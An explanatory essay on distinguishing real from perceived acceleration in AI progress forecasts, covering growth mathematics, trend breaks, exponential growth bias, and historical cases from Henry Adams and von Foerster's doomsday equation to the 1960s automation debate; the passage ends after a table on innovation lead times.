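# Telling real acceleration from perceived acceleration when forecasting AI progress

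## What acceleration means and why steady growth can feel like it

Forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) usually measure how fast AI systems have been improving and extend the trend to predict a date. That date depends heavily on whether the trend is a straight line or bends upward, so they have to ask whether progress is speeding up or only seems to be. As of December 2026, the evidence is mixed. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November by METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, put progress at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, at about twice the earlier pace on well-defined tasks. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Two weeks after METR's report, the technology writer Ramez Naam objected in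 *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) that the tasks AI completes inside OpenAI and Google are far shorter than the popular trend lines imply.

People have claimed for more than a century that technology is speeding up, and some of them were right. Checking such a claim requires a few definitions, because people use "accelerating" in everyday speech to mean several different things.

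### Level, rate and acceleration

The level of a quantity is its value at a given moment, such as the best AI model's score on a test. The rate is how fast the level changes. Acceleration is a lasting rise in the rate.

If a quantity stands at 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 in five successive years, its yearly gains are 1, 2, 4 and 8. It is therefore accelerating when measured in units gained per year, but not in percentage terms, because it grows by 100% every year. Both measurements are correct, so getting a single answer means choosing a scale, and the sensible choice is the one on which the earlier trend was a straight line. For this series that is the logarithmic scale, where equal distances stand for equal multiples, so the series is not accelerating. It would be if the next value were above 32 and growth stayed above 100% in later years.

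Anyone claiming acceleration also needs to specify which quantity is accelerating. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (2026), Todd puts revenue growth at the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, at 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and an annualised 8-fold in early 2026. By Todd's account, OpenAI had been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic 10-fold, and total growth sped up largely because Anthropic came to make up more of the total. In a hypothetical example, if one company's revenue starts at 90 and triples every year while another's starts at 10 and grows tenfold, their combined revenue grows 3.7-fold, then 4.9-fold, then 6.9-fold, although neither company's growth rate changes. The acceleration in the total is real, but the combined growth rate can never exceed the faster company's tenfold rate.

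### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

Exponential growth is growth by a constant percentage per period. With x for the quantity, t for time and g for the growth rate, the formula is

dx/dt = gx

The left side is the amount x gains per unit of time. This gain grows in proportion to x, so as a share of x it stays at g. The solution is x = x₀·exp(gt), where x₀ is the starting value, and the doubling time is ln 2/g, or about 0.69/g. At 2% a year, every doubling takes about 35 years. The quantity eventually becomes enormous, but it is finite on every date because infinitely many doublings would take forever.

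Hyperbolic growth comes from a small change to the exponent:

dx/dt = ax^(1+ε), with ε above zero

Here a is a constant. Dividing both sides by x gives a percentage growth rate of ax^ε, which rises as x rises. The solution is

x = (x₀^(−ε) − εat)^(−1/ε)

The expression in the brackets shrinks steadily and hits zero when t = 1/(εax₀^ε). Zero raised to a negative power is infinite, so the formula has an end date. The doubling times give the same result with less algebra. Each doubling takes less time than the one before by a fixed factor, 2^ε, and a series of times that shrinks by a fixed factor has a finite sum. *Financial bubbles* (2014) works through the case of a population that first doubles in 34.65 years and whose growth rate then doubles with every doubling of the population. The second doubling takes about 17.3 years and the third about 8.7, and the whole infinite series adds up to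 69.3 years. (If the rate rises continuously with the population instead of in steps, the end comes sooner, after 50 years.)

Nothing real becomes infinite, so the formula must fail by the end date. That date is also hard to confirm from data. According to *Finite-Time Singularity Signature of Hyperinflation*, a study of runaway prices, a process's doubling time cannot shrink below one step when the process moves in discrete steps. The curve then becomes a double exponential, whose growth rate itself grows exponentially and which has no end date. In practice, nobody can tell the two curves apart until the supposed end is about one step away. A growth rate can also rise more gently. If it starts at 10% a year and gains one percentage point every year, it rises forever, but the growing quantity never becomes infinite.

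*Explaining the Origin of the Anthropocene and Predicting Its Future* (2017) stresses that in hyperbolic growth the growth rate climbs smoothly over the whole range, so there is no date when slow growth becomes fast. Hyperbolic growth also misleads people because on an ordinary chart it looks like a long flat stretch followed by a near-vertical rise. This makes them look for an event at the bend, though usually nothing happened there.

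### Why the scale matters

A logarithmic scale is a natural choice for dollars or arithmetic operations because these quantities have a true zero, so percentage changes in them are meaningful. It also suits METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, that a model completes with a stated success rate, usually 50%. A horizon that goes from one hour to two to four over equal periods has grown at a steady rate. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) therefore takes the logarithm of the time horizon before fitting any trend, which makes the points lie roughly on a line.

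An index scored in points is harder to interpret. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines a model's results on many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into one score. For its report, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, also built a comparable index for mathematics. In the mathematics index, a model's chance of answering a question correctly depends on the gap between the model's ability and the question's difficulty. Epoch AI fixed the scale by giving Claude Sonnet 3.5 a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150.

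Those two anchors are arbitrary, like the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit, but shifting or stretching a scale cannot turn steady growth into acceleration or slowdown. The choice of statistical model is harder. Under this model's formula, a ten-point gain multiplies the odds of answering a given question correctly by the same factor anywhere on the scale. That is a reasonable way to space out abilities, but others exist. Suppose the best model scores 100, 110 and 120 in three successive years. Progress in points is steady. The percentage gain falls from 10% to 9%, but that means nothing because the scale's zero is a convention. If a model's economic value doubles with every ten points, then value has gone from 1 to 2 to 4, and someone measuring progress in dollars gained will see it speed up.

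Smoothly re-scaling an index can create or remove a gradual curve, but it can't remove a sharp bend or change the ratio of the slopes immediately before and after it. "The index gained 10 points a year until spring and 20 afterwards" is therefore a more robust claim than "the index has been curving upward for years", provided there are enough data to show that the change was sudden.

### Level jumps and trend breaks

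A trend break is a date at which the slope of a fitted trend changes. A level jump is a one-time gain after which the old slope resumes. The two can look identical at first, but they have very different consequences for a forecast. In the invented scores below, five models come out half a year apart, and scores rise by 5 points with each release through the fourth.

| Half-years since the start | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
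|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed score | 100 | 105 | 110 | 115 | 125 | | | |
| If it was a level jump | 100 | 105 | 110 | 115 | 125 | 130 | 135 | 140 |
| If it was a trend break | 100 | 105 | 110 | 115 | 125 | 135 | 145 | 155 |

The fifth model gains 10 points. A single jump of 5 points on top of the old slope fits all five scores, and so does a doubling of the slope after the fourth model, so the five scores can't distinguish the two. The sixth score could if measurement were exact. If each score can be off by 4 or 5 points in either direction, the forecaster probably has to wait for the seventh or eighth, when the two forecasts differ by 10 to 15 points. This wait is the detection lag, the time between a change in trend and when the available data could show it. The fifth score may also have been a fluke, in which case the sixth would be 125, back on the old line.

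Todd faced this situation in 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that looked like six months of progress in two months on the company's internal index. Todd thought the most plausible explanations were a fluke or an unusually large increase in training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model), but could not rule out a lasting speed-up. A large compute increase would bring later gains forward without raising the long-run rate. Jumps and breaks can also happen at the same time. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a reader of METR's Anthropic report redrew its chart as a jump plus a slope 1.63 times as steep as before, a smaller change than the doubling in the headlines.

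### Where false impressions come from

Perceived acceleration is the impression or report that progress is speeding up, whether or not a measured rate has risen. Steady exponential growth produces it in several ways.

Steady growth can feel like acceleration partly because the absolute gains keep getting larger. In the series 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, the last year added 8 units, as much as had accumulated before it, and the year before added 4 to the existing 4. Under steady doubling, people in every period can truthfully report as much new progress as in all of earlier history, so a forecaster can't use such a report to judge whether that period is special.

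People also expect too little from steady growth. *Intuition and exponential growth* gives the usual name for this tendency, exponential growth bias. In the classic experiments, from 1975, the psychologists Wagenaar and Sagaria showed people five successive values of a growing quantity, such as 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148, as numbers or as a graph, and asked them to continue the series by intuition. *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* (Timmers and Wagenaar, 1977) summarises the results: people correctly multiplied by a constant factor at each step, but the factor was much too small. Where the true factor was exp(b), they behaved as if it were α·exp(βb), where α is a general willingness to name large numbers and β is the share of the true exponent that a person takes into account. For most participants, β was about 0.20 with numbers and 0.04 with graphs.

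For example, if α is 1 and β is 0.20, someone who has just seen 148 will expect about 181 next, but the actual value is 403. For five steps ahead, they will expect about 402, but the actual value is 22,026. As long as the steady growth lasts, every new value will be higher than they expected, and they could easily mistake this for acceleration. That they would make this mistake is an inference, because the experiments tested predictions and nobody asked the participants whether the growth had sped up.

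The exact values deserve some caution, because Hamann (2022), in *On getting it right by being wrong*, calls Wagenaar and Sagaria's much-cited study "seriously flawed". Other research supports the general finding. Wagenaar and Timmers (1978), in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points*, tested 128 psychology students and found β close to zero in every group. People made a similar error about real events in March 2020, when participants in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* guessed the total number of coronavirus cases on each of the past five days. Their average guesses formed nearly a straight line, too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and they underestimated the growth by 45.7%.

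It is less clear how far these findings apply to professional forecasters. The students in the 1977 and 1978 experiments had 20 or 30 seconds per problem, and those in 1977 were told not to calculate, whereas a forecaster can plot the data on a logarithmic scale and lay a ruler along them. Presentation also matters a good deal. When Timmers and Wagenaar showed students falling series instead of rising ones, about a quarter of the students extrapolated correctly. People may therefore judge steady progress better from a falling price per unit of computing than from a rising amount of computing per dollar.

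In a 1978 study, Wagenaar and Timmers showed students the same stretch of growth as three, five or seven values. The extrapolations of students who saw seven values were about a third as high as those of students who saw three. Wagenaar and Timmers explain that people judge growth from the differences between neighbouring values, which shrink when there are more values. If that carries over to AI, frequent small releases would lower people's expectations of progress and so make the eventual total more surprising.

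Frequent releases also mislead more directly, by making steady progress feel faster. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 less than three months after Opus 4.5, and Mythos two months after that, and Todd remarked that "it feels like an acceleration." Suppose capability rises by a steady 12 points a year. A company that releases a model every six months announces a gain of 6 points twice a year. If it switches to a release every two months, it announces a gain of 2 points six times a year. It sets three times as many records, but capability still rises by 12 points a year. Epoch AI warns that a higher release cadence "mechanically looks like faster progress" under some ways of preparing the data, so as a check it also fits its curves to daily values interpolated between records. Users do gain from the switch, because the newest model available to them is on average one month old instead of three.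 This is a one-time gain of two months of progress, or a level jump in the terms used above.

Steady progress can also feel like acceleration because people find a model useful only once it is reliable enough, and this is possibly the strongest reason for people who use AI at work. By Todd's figures, Opus 4.6 could complete 14-hour tasks half the time but reached 80% success only on tasks of about one hour. A manager who won't delegate anything below 80% would have had no use for it on the longer tasks. Suppose the odds of success on some task double every six months, so that the success rate goes from 20% to 33%, 50%, 67% and then 80%. The improvement is steady, but the manager sees four useless models followed by a useful one. That change matters to the office, and perhaps to the economy if many offices have similar standards. But the many people who then report a sudden leap have all noticed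 models pass the same threshold, so their number adds little evidence that the underlying rate of progress has risen.

An impression of acceleration may still be correct, but it would arise under both steady growth and real acceleration, so it can't be used to tell which is happening.

### Three separate claims

Arguments about AI often confuse three claims: that the rate of progress has risen, that it will keep rising, and that it will end in an explosion. Scripps News's *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), for example, reports that Anthropic develops its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier, which is a claim about a past rise. But the headline's phrase "rapidly accelerating" suggests that the rise is continuing.

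Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, separates three steps. The essay starts from METR's doubled rate, argues that the speed-up could compound as better AI does more of the research, and says that a naive extrapolation would then imply superintelligence within a year. Each step needs its own evidence. Past measurements can show that a rate has risen, but whether it will keep rising depends on the cause, and on whether that cause is getting stronger faster than the work gets harder. Cotra gives a reason to doubt that it will. Researchers use up the easy improvements sooner when they work faster, so AI has to help them more and more just to hold progress at its new pace.

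An explosion also requires the growth rate to rise with the level of capability, as in the hyperbolic formula, and to keep rising for long enough before a shortage of chips, data or anything else stops it. Naam's *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) takes a sceptical view of this claim about AI that improves itself. A reader could accept every number in METR's report and still agree with Naam.

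Suppose an index that used to gain 10 points a year gains 20 this year. Three different paths could begin with that same 20-point gain. If the new rate holds, the index will have gained 100 points after five years, counting this one. If the yearly gain instead grows by 10 points every year, the five-year total is 200, and the score stays finite however long the pattern continues. If each further 20 points takes half as long as the previous 20, the formula gives an infinite score two years from the start of this year.

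## Curves extended to a date: Henry Adams in 1904 and Heinz von Foerster in 1960

Henry Adams, an American historian, and Heinz von Foerster, an Austrian-American physicist, each extended a rising historical curve to a date, and all of their dates have now passed. Adams started with a steady exponential trend, which broke within about a decade. The acceleration von Foerster extended was real and had lasted for centuries, but it ended about three years after the forecast appeared.

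### Adams's law and the coal record

Adams wrote *A Law of Acceleration* in 1904 as a chapter of his autobiography, *The Education of Henry Adams*. He measured the progress of society by the world's coal output, which by his account doubled every ten years between 1840 and 1900. He counted this output as "utilized power" rather than tons, and he estimated that engines got three to four times as much work from a ton of coal in 1900 as in 1840.

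The arithmetic holds up well. Vaclav Smil's historical estimates of world energy use, published by Our World in Data, put the energy from coal at about 16 times as much in 1900 as in 1840. Multiplying by four for better engines gives 64, the same as six doublings in 60 years. Adams also checked his rate against ocean steamers. A passenger in 1905 could cross the ocean on a steamer of 30,000 horsepower. Halving that figure every ten years gives 234 horsepower for 1835, which Adams thought accurate enough.

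But growth with a constant doubling time is exponential, not accelerating. Growth accelerated only if the doubling time was longer in earlier centuries. Adams suggested 25 or 50 years for the eighteenth century, but he had no data for it and admitted that "theory may assume what it likes". The chapter vividly conveys a feeling of acceleration, but steady doubling would also produce that feeling. Before he was six, Adams had seen the ocean steamer, the railway, the telegraph and the daguerreotype arrive, and in old age he felt that new forces were flinging him about.

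Adams forecast that every American alive in 2000 would know how to control unlimited power. He also said that ten more years of study would show whether the law held, which turned out to be about right. The table shows Smil's estimates as multiples of the 1900 level. For comparison, it also extends the coal trend of 1840 to 1900 (a doubling every 15 years, before any allowance for better engines).

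| | 1900 | 1910 | 1920 | 1950 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy from coal | 1 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 4.8 |
| Energy from coal, oil and gas | 1 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 3.4 | 16 |
| Old coal trend continued | 1 | 1.6 | 2.5 | 10 | 102 |

Coal stayed close to its old trend until around the First World War, but grew by less than half in the forty years after 1910. Wars and the Depression account for some of the shortfall, and oil replaced some coal, but coal, oil and gas combined also fell below the old trend. Fossil energy grew quickly again between 1950 and 1970, doubling about every 14 years, and then slowed.

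Adams's forecast does worse on his own measure, utilized power. Ten doublings between 1900 and 2000 would have multiplied it by 1,024, but the supply of fossil energy grew only 16-fold. Better engines can't explain the 64-fold difference, because a good steam engine in 1900 already turned at least a tenth of its coal's heat into work, so its efficiency could rise at most tenfold. The steamer rule gives about 31 million horsepower for a ship in 2005, but the most powerful ships then afloat, nuclear aircraft carriers, had fewer than 300,000.

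### Adams's phases

Adams finished a second essay, "The Rule of Phase Applied to History", on 1 January 1909. His brother Brooks published it in *The Degradation of the Democratic Dogma* (1919), the year after Henry died. The essay compares history to a substance that passes from ice to water to steam. Under its rule, change really does accelerate, because each phase of human thought lasts the square root of the number of years in the phase before.

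Adams took 1600 to 1900 as a mechanical phase of 300 years, which implies a religious phase of 90,000 years before it. The electric phase would last about 17.5 years, until 1917. An "ethereal" phase of about four years would follow and bring thought to the limit of its possibilities in 1921. Adams added that if the mechanical phase ran for another hundred years, the final phase would last until about 2025.

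This rule fails even without a comparison to history, because the square root of a length of time depends on the unit. Three hundred years are 3,600 months, whose square root is 60 months, so someone counting in months would end the electric phase in 1905. Someone counting in centuries would take the square root of 3, get 1.7 centuries, and end the phase around 2073. The series also ends in 1921 only because Adams stopped counting at the fourth phase. Repeated square roots of a number above 1 approach 1 but never reach it, so the four-year phase would be followed by phases of about 2, 1.4 and 1.2 years, and so on forever. Since every phase lasts more than a year, the series has no final date.

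It is hard to know how literally Henry Adams meant the dates. Brooks Adams recalled that Henry "dearly loved paradox" but was intensely serious about his philosophy. In the essay, Henry allows that the limit of thought might be only a long stationary period, and he leaves the physicist to try another formula if this one disagrees with the facts. But he attached no measurable quantity to a phase, so it is not clear which facts could disagree with the formula.

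### The doomsday equation

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, chose a quantity that people can count: the population of the world. They collected 24 published estimates running from the time of Christ to 1958, and left out any that seemed to copy one another. Then they fitted a curve by least squares, the method that makes the squared gaps between curve and data as small as possible:

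N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

Here N is the number of people and t is the calendar year. The curve typically differed from the population estimates by about 7%. Under the formula, the yearly growth rate equals 0.99 divided by the number of years left until 2026.87, so it doubles whenever the remaining time halves. The population doubles in about half the remaining time. The paper prints this fraction as 0.445, which does not follow from its general equation. This growth is hyperbolic, and the formula gives an infinite population at 2026.87.

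The fraction 0.87 of a year falls on 13 November, which was also von Foerster's birthday. In Gibbs's *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (2026), the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen calls the exact day a joke. The fitted date had a margin of 5.5 years either way. That margin reflects how precisely the data determine where the curve ends, assuming the curve continues to hold. It leaves out the main risk, that the curve would stop holding.

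Von Foerster and his colleagues defended their formula by calculating that Charlemagne could have used it to predict doomsday to within 300 years, and Napoleon to within 30. They themselves had to extrapolate only 4% past their last observation. But the 4% is a share of the years since Christ, and over that period the formula takes the population from under 3 billion to infinity. The paper also reports that the curve, extended backwards, puts the first human being about 200 billion years ago, which is long before the universe existed.

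The table compares the formula's values with United Nations estimates. The UN figures for 2026 are projections from its 2024 revision, as given in Statistics Times' *World population* (2026).

| | 1975 | 2000 | 2020 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population under the formula (billions) | 3.59 | 6.88 | 26.6 | 479 |
| UN population (billions) | 4.07 | 6.17 | 7.89 | 8.30 |
| Yearly growth rate under the formula | 1.9% | 3.7% | 14% | 268% |
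| Actual yearly growth rate | about 1.9% | about 1.3% | under 1% | 0.83% |

The formula's figure was 12% too low in 1975, 12% too high in 2000, and more than three times the actual population by 2020. Anyone judging it by the size of the population would have thought it sound for over thirty years. In 1987, when *Science* published Umpleby's "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", the population was about 8% above the formula's figure. According to Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, it was still ahead in 1994, halfway between the paper and its predicted doomsday. The historian Alan MacEachern, whom Gibbs also interviewed, thinks the formula began to lose accuracy around 1993.

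A forecaster who compared growth rates could have seen the formula's failure coming more than a decade before one who compared population totals. The growth rate peaked in 1963 at just over 2% a year, according to UN data reported in *Global population growth peaked six decades ago* (Ortiz-Ospina, 2026). The formula required only about 1.6% that year, so population was growing faster than the formula predicted, and the resulting lead hid the later slowdown. By the mid-1970s the actual rate had fallen to the rate the formula required. In 1987, when population was still "ahead of schedule", it was growing at about 1.8% a year and the formula required 2.5%.

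Checking the formula against birth rates would also have helped. The highest national birth rates on record are around 55 per thousand people a year, so even if nobody died, population could hardly grow faster than 5.5% a year. The formula passes that rate in about 2009, so it had to fail by then, whatever happened to food, land or family size.

The world population growth rate has now fallen to well under half its peak. The United Nations (2024) expects world population to reach about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and then decline slightly. Population may peak sooner, because fertility is probably already below the level at which a generation replaces itself, according to an analysis covered in IFLScience's *Has The World Already Dropped Below Replacement Fertility Rate?* (2026).

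Whether all this counts against von Foerster depends on the paper's purpose. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, recalls discussing the paper with him and describes it as tongue-in-cheek, a way of pressing people to curb population growth before the planet's limits did. The subtitle supports this reading, since it makes the date conditional on growth continuing as it had for two thousand years. The last section proposes a "peoplo-stat", a mechanism to keep births equal to deaths. But the paper also concludes "with considerable confidence" that technology would keep pace with population for at least three more generations. Although the forecast of infinity was a joke, von Foerster seems to have been serious in claiming that nothing in the existing trend would stop growth by itself.

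### Why population sped up and why it stopped

Biologists usually assume that crowding slows a population's growth because its members compete for food. Von Foerster and colleagues suggested that people are different because communication lets them form coalitions against nature. A bigger coalition may do better, so the growth rate rises with the number of people.

The economist Michael Kremer turned a similar idea into a model in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). It rests on two assumptions. Each person has the same chance of thinking of something useful however many others there are, and everybody can use an idea once somebody has had it. Technology then improves at a percentage rate proportional to population. The other assumption comes from Thomas Malthus: when output per person rises above subsistence, more children survive, until the extra people have used up the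 gain. Population therefore grows in step with technology. Putting the two together, with b as a constant, gives

dN/dt = bN²

The percentage growth rate is bN, so it doubles when the population doubles. The solution is N = 1/(b(T − t)), where T is the end date. This is von Foerster's equation with an exponent of 1 instead of 0.99.

Kremer tested the model by comparing population with its growth rate from a million years BC to 1990, and found the two roughly proportional until recent decades. Another test compared the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island, which rising seas cut off from one another when the ice sheets melted about 12,000 years ago. If more people produce more ideas, the larger regions should have pulled ahead, and by about 1500 they broadly had. The Old World had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas and then Australia. Tasmania's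 tools were simpler still, and the people of Flinders Island had died out. This evidence is more persuasive than the long time series because it doesn't depend on guesses about prehistoric growth rates. Still, it covers only five places, and Eurasia also had more plants and animals suited to farming.

The loop broke when higher income stopped leading to more births. As countries grew richer, parents began to have fewer children, first in Europe and North America and later almost everywhere. New ideas still raised output, but the gains now raised income per person instead of population. Kremer's full model accounts for this by having population growth rise with income in poor societies and fall with it in rich ones.

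Population growth surged before the break because medicine, sanitation and better food had cut death rates while birth rates stayed high. Falling death rates can raise growth only until few early deaths remain to prevent. Von Foerster and colleagues had calculated that stabilising the population would mean cutting the birth rate to about half its 1960 level, which they expected to be extraordinarily difficult. Shendruk (2026) notes in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* that the global birth rate is now roughly half what it was in 1960. Apart from the effect of China's one-child policy, the fall came mostly from parents' own choices.

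In his essay *1960* (2019), Scott Alexander calls this the cancellation of the singularity. He writes that industrial machinery made up for some of the lost population growth, but societies stopped turning their extra output into extra researchers at the old rate. Forecasts of an AI-driven growth explosion assume that machines could restore the link between output and researchers.

### Whether long-run growth was ever hyperbolic

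Since ideas now raise income more than they raise population, world output might be a better quantity to fit. David Roodman fitted it in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), using estimates of output from 10,000 BC to 2019 and a model that adds random shocks to hyperbolic growth. The model's median path reached infinity in 2047. Roodman took this as a sign that the world economy is less stable than standard models imply and could either take off or collapse, though he did not expect infinite output.

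World output over the past half-century fits a hyperbola badly. On a smooth hyperbola, the growth rate doubles whenever the time left before the end date halves. If the end date is 2047, the time left halved from 84 years in 1963 to 42 in 2005, so growth should have doubled. Instead, it slowed from nearly 5% a year between 1950 and 1973 to an average of between 3% and 4% since then. Roodman's model includes random shocks, so the slowdown could be bad luck, but after fifty years it looks more like a trend break.

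The economist Robin Hanson had read the same history differently. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000) describes a few long periods, each with a steady rate of growth, and fairly quick changes to faster growth between them. In Hanson's later summary, the economy doubled about every 250,000 years under hunting, every 900 years under farming and every 15 years under industry.

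Choosing between the two accounts requires good early data, and Ben Garfinkel argues in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) that nobody has it. Many ancient population figures are little more than guesses. The US Census Bureau's compilation of historical estimates gives 1 to 10 million people for 10,000 BC and 170 to 400 million for AD 1, so the average doubling time could be anywhere from 1,200 to 2,400 years. Even knowing the average would not show whether growth sped up over that period, which is what the dispute is about.

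Where the data are a little better, they do not favour a smooth hyperbola. Von Foerster's formula gives 95 million people for AD 1, far below the lowest of the Census Bureau's figures, and almost double that, 187 million, for AD 1000. The later estimates for AD 1000 run from about 250 to 345 million, which overlaps with the range for AD 1, so population may have hardly grown in between. The 7% fit of 1960 was based on the estimates available then, and historians later revised some of them a great deal.

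A defender of the hyperbola can reply that plagues and collapsing empires may hold population down for centuries without changing the underlying trend. The feedback from people to ideas also explains why growth was faster under farming than under hunting, and faster again under industry, whereas Hanson has to propose a separate cause for each change. This is a fair reason to take the feedback seriously, but it gives little support for an end date, because shocks large enough to cancel a thousand years of growth could also move the date by centuries.

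Hanson's account weakly suggests that a new and much faster mode of growth could appear within the next century. But it contains only two earlier transitions, thousands of years apart, which are too few to predict when a third would occur.

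## The automation alarm of the 1960s

Four years after von Foerster's doomsday paper, a group of writers, academics and activists announced that computers were making most human labour unnecessary. A US government commission on automation soon examined much the same claim. It relied mainly on labour productivity, or output per hour worked, which economists still use to judge such claims.

### The Triple Revolution

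The Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964) sent its memorandum to President Lyndon Johnson on 22 March 1964. The memorandum described revolutions in weapons, human rights and production, but was mostly about production. The committee used the word "cybernation" for the combination of computers with self-regulating machines, which it thought would give "almost unlimited productive capacity" while needing less and less human labour. It argued that machines were breaking the link between work and income, and that the government should therefore guarantee every family an adequate income as a right.

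The thirty-five signatories included the chemist Linus Pauling, the economists Gunnar Myrdal and Robert Heilbroner, the publisher of *Scientific American*, the civil rights organiser Bayard Rustin, the student leaders Tom Hayden and Todd Gitlin, and James Boggs, a Detroit car worker. Only two signatories gave their occupation as consulting on computers or automation. Myrdal noted that he agreed broadly, "though not entirely so".

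The memorandum made a checkable claim that productivity growth had accelerated, with output per man-hour rising by more than 3.5% a year from 1961 to 1963, faster than its postwar average. The committee dated the "first visible upsurge" of cybernation to 1960 and expected productivity growth to quicken further. It also noted that official unemployment had stayed at or above 5.5% during the 1960s, and estimated that over 8 million people wanted work, twice the official count.

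The period from 1961 to 1963 is a short one for judging a trend, and it began as the economy was leaving a recession. Productivity usually grows quickly in a recovery because firms can sell more for a while before they need to hire. It would probably have grown quickly in those years even without an automation revolution.

### The commission's test

Johnson had already asked Congress for a commission on automation, and the signers predicted in their covering letter that such steps would fall short. Congress created the commission in August 1964. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books later said its purpose was "to exorcise the specter of technological unemployment". Its 14 members included the economist Robert Solow, the sociologist Daniel Bell, the car workers' leader Walter Reuther and the head of IBM, Thomas Watson Jr. Watson dissociated himself from any recommendation about computers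 because IBM sold them.

The National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress published *Technology and the American Economy* in February 1966. The commission could find no direct way to measure technological change, so it used output per man-hour. That measure also depends on workers' education and the amount of equipment per worker, but the commission reasoned that any technological change big enough to transform the economy should show up there.

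Output per man-hour in private businesses and farms together grew by 2% a year from about 1910 to 1945, and by 3.2% a year between 1947 and 1965. Without farming, the rate was 2% before the war and 2.5% after it, so more than half of the increase disappears. Farm productivity was rising by 5.7% a year, and the number of farmers and farm workers fell from 8.2 million in 1947 to 4.8 million in 1964. When someone leaves a farm that produces little per hour for a factory that produces more, average productivity rises even if neither workplace improves. That source of growth runs out when few people are left on farms. The pre-war figure also includes the Depression, so it is a doubtful standard for normal growth.

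The commission concluded that the pace of change had increased, but that "a sharp break in the continuity of technical progress has not occurred". It also thought a break unlikely in the following decade. It did not dismiss the increase, which had shortened the time it took output per hour to double from about 35 years to 22. Reuther and four other members complained that the report lacked urgency, given that the growth rate had risen by more than half. Two industrialists on the commission, Philip Sporn and Patrick Haggerty, saw automation as a continuation of 200 years of progress. The members all had the same figures but disagreed about how large an increase should cause alarm.

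The commission blamed weak demand for the rise in unemployment from 2.9% in 1953 to 5.6% in 1960, and argued that government policy could have prevented it. For unemployment to stay level, output has to grow as fast as productivity and the labour force combined, less any fall in working hours. The commission expected economy-wide productivity, including government, to grow by about 2.8% a year and the labour force by 1.9%, while hours fell by perhaps 0.3%. Output would then have to grow by about 4.4% a year to keep unemployment from rising. Between 1953 and 1960, it had grown by only 2.4% a year.

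A large tax cut in early 1964 tested that explanation. More spending would bring people back to work if they lacked jobs because customers were spending too little, but not if machines had made them unnecessary. Unemployment was 5.1% when Congress created the commission and 4.0% when the commission finished its report. It had fallen to 3.8% by publication, according to Conversable Economist (2014), an economics blog. In 1965, the rate fell from 7.6% to 5.9% among workers with no more than eight years of schooling, but only from 1.5% to 1.4% among college graduates. The larger fall among the less educated workers is hard to reconcile with the committee's view that machines were surpassing the abilities of the least educated.

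Spending on the Vietnam War also raised demand, and the signers had already argued that military budgets were hiding the true level of unemployment. Their forecast for private employers is therefore a better test. They expected private firms to create no significant number of jobs in the coming years if cybernation spread through services as predicted. Private employment grew from about 49 million jobs in 1964 to 63 million in 1973, according to official payroll figures.

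### The slowdown after 1973

Later data allow a direct check of the committee's date of 1960. The table gives average yearly growth in American business outside farming, from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Contributions to labor productivity growth*. Multifactor productivity is output per combined unit of labour and capital. It is the closest of these measures to technological progress because its growth excludes gains from better-trained workers and additional equipment.

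| | 1948–60 | 1960–73 | 1973–81 | 1981–97 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour productivity | 2.8% | 3.0% | 1.1% | 1.7% |
| Part due to more capital per hour | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Part due to multifactor productivity | 1.7 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 0.7 |

Productivity growth after 1960 was only 0.2 percentage points faster than before, so the "upsurge" of 1961 to 1963 was mostly temporary. Growth then fell sharply in 1973, raising the time productivity would take to double from 23 years to about 63. Firms were still adding equipment as quickly as before, but multifactor productivity had stopped growing. The exact end years matter little, since the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Average annual rate of change of productivity growth* shows a similar fall, from 2.8% in 1947–73 to 1.2% in 1973–79. Growth stayed low until it picked up after 1995.

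The commission was right that productivity growth would not rise much above 2.8% in the next decade, but it did not warn of the slump. Its account of unemployment held up better. High unemployment turned out to be possible without fast automation. In 1975, productivity was growing slowly, yet unemployment averaged 8.5%, far above the rate that had alarmed the signers in 1964.

Alvin Toffler's bestseller *Future Shock* appeared in 1970, three years before the productivity slowdown. Toffler argued that people were suffering from too much change in too short a time. The slowdown does not refute this, because he was writing about how often people changed homes, jobs, possessions and friends, and these can change quickly while output per hour stagnates. But a reader who took the book's popularity as evidence that technology was about to transform production would have been misled.

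### From discovery to market

Toffler also claimed, more narrowly, that inventions were reaching users ever faster. He cited a study by Frank Lynn that the commission had used in 1966. Lynn measured the incubation period of 20 major innovations, from the basic discovery to the start of commercial development, and their development period, from then until a product was on the market.

| Average years | 1885–1919 | 1920–44 | 1945–64 |
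|---|---|---|---|
| Incubation | 30 | 16 | 9 |
| Commercial development | 7 | 8 | 5 |
| Total | 37 | 24 | 14 |

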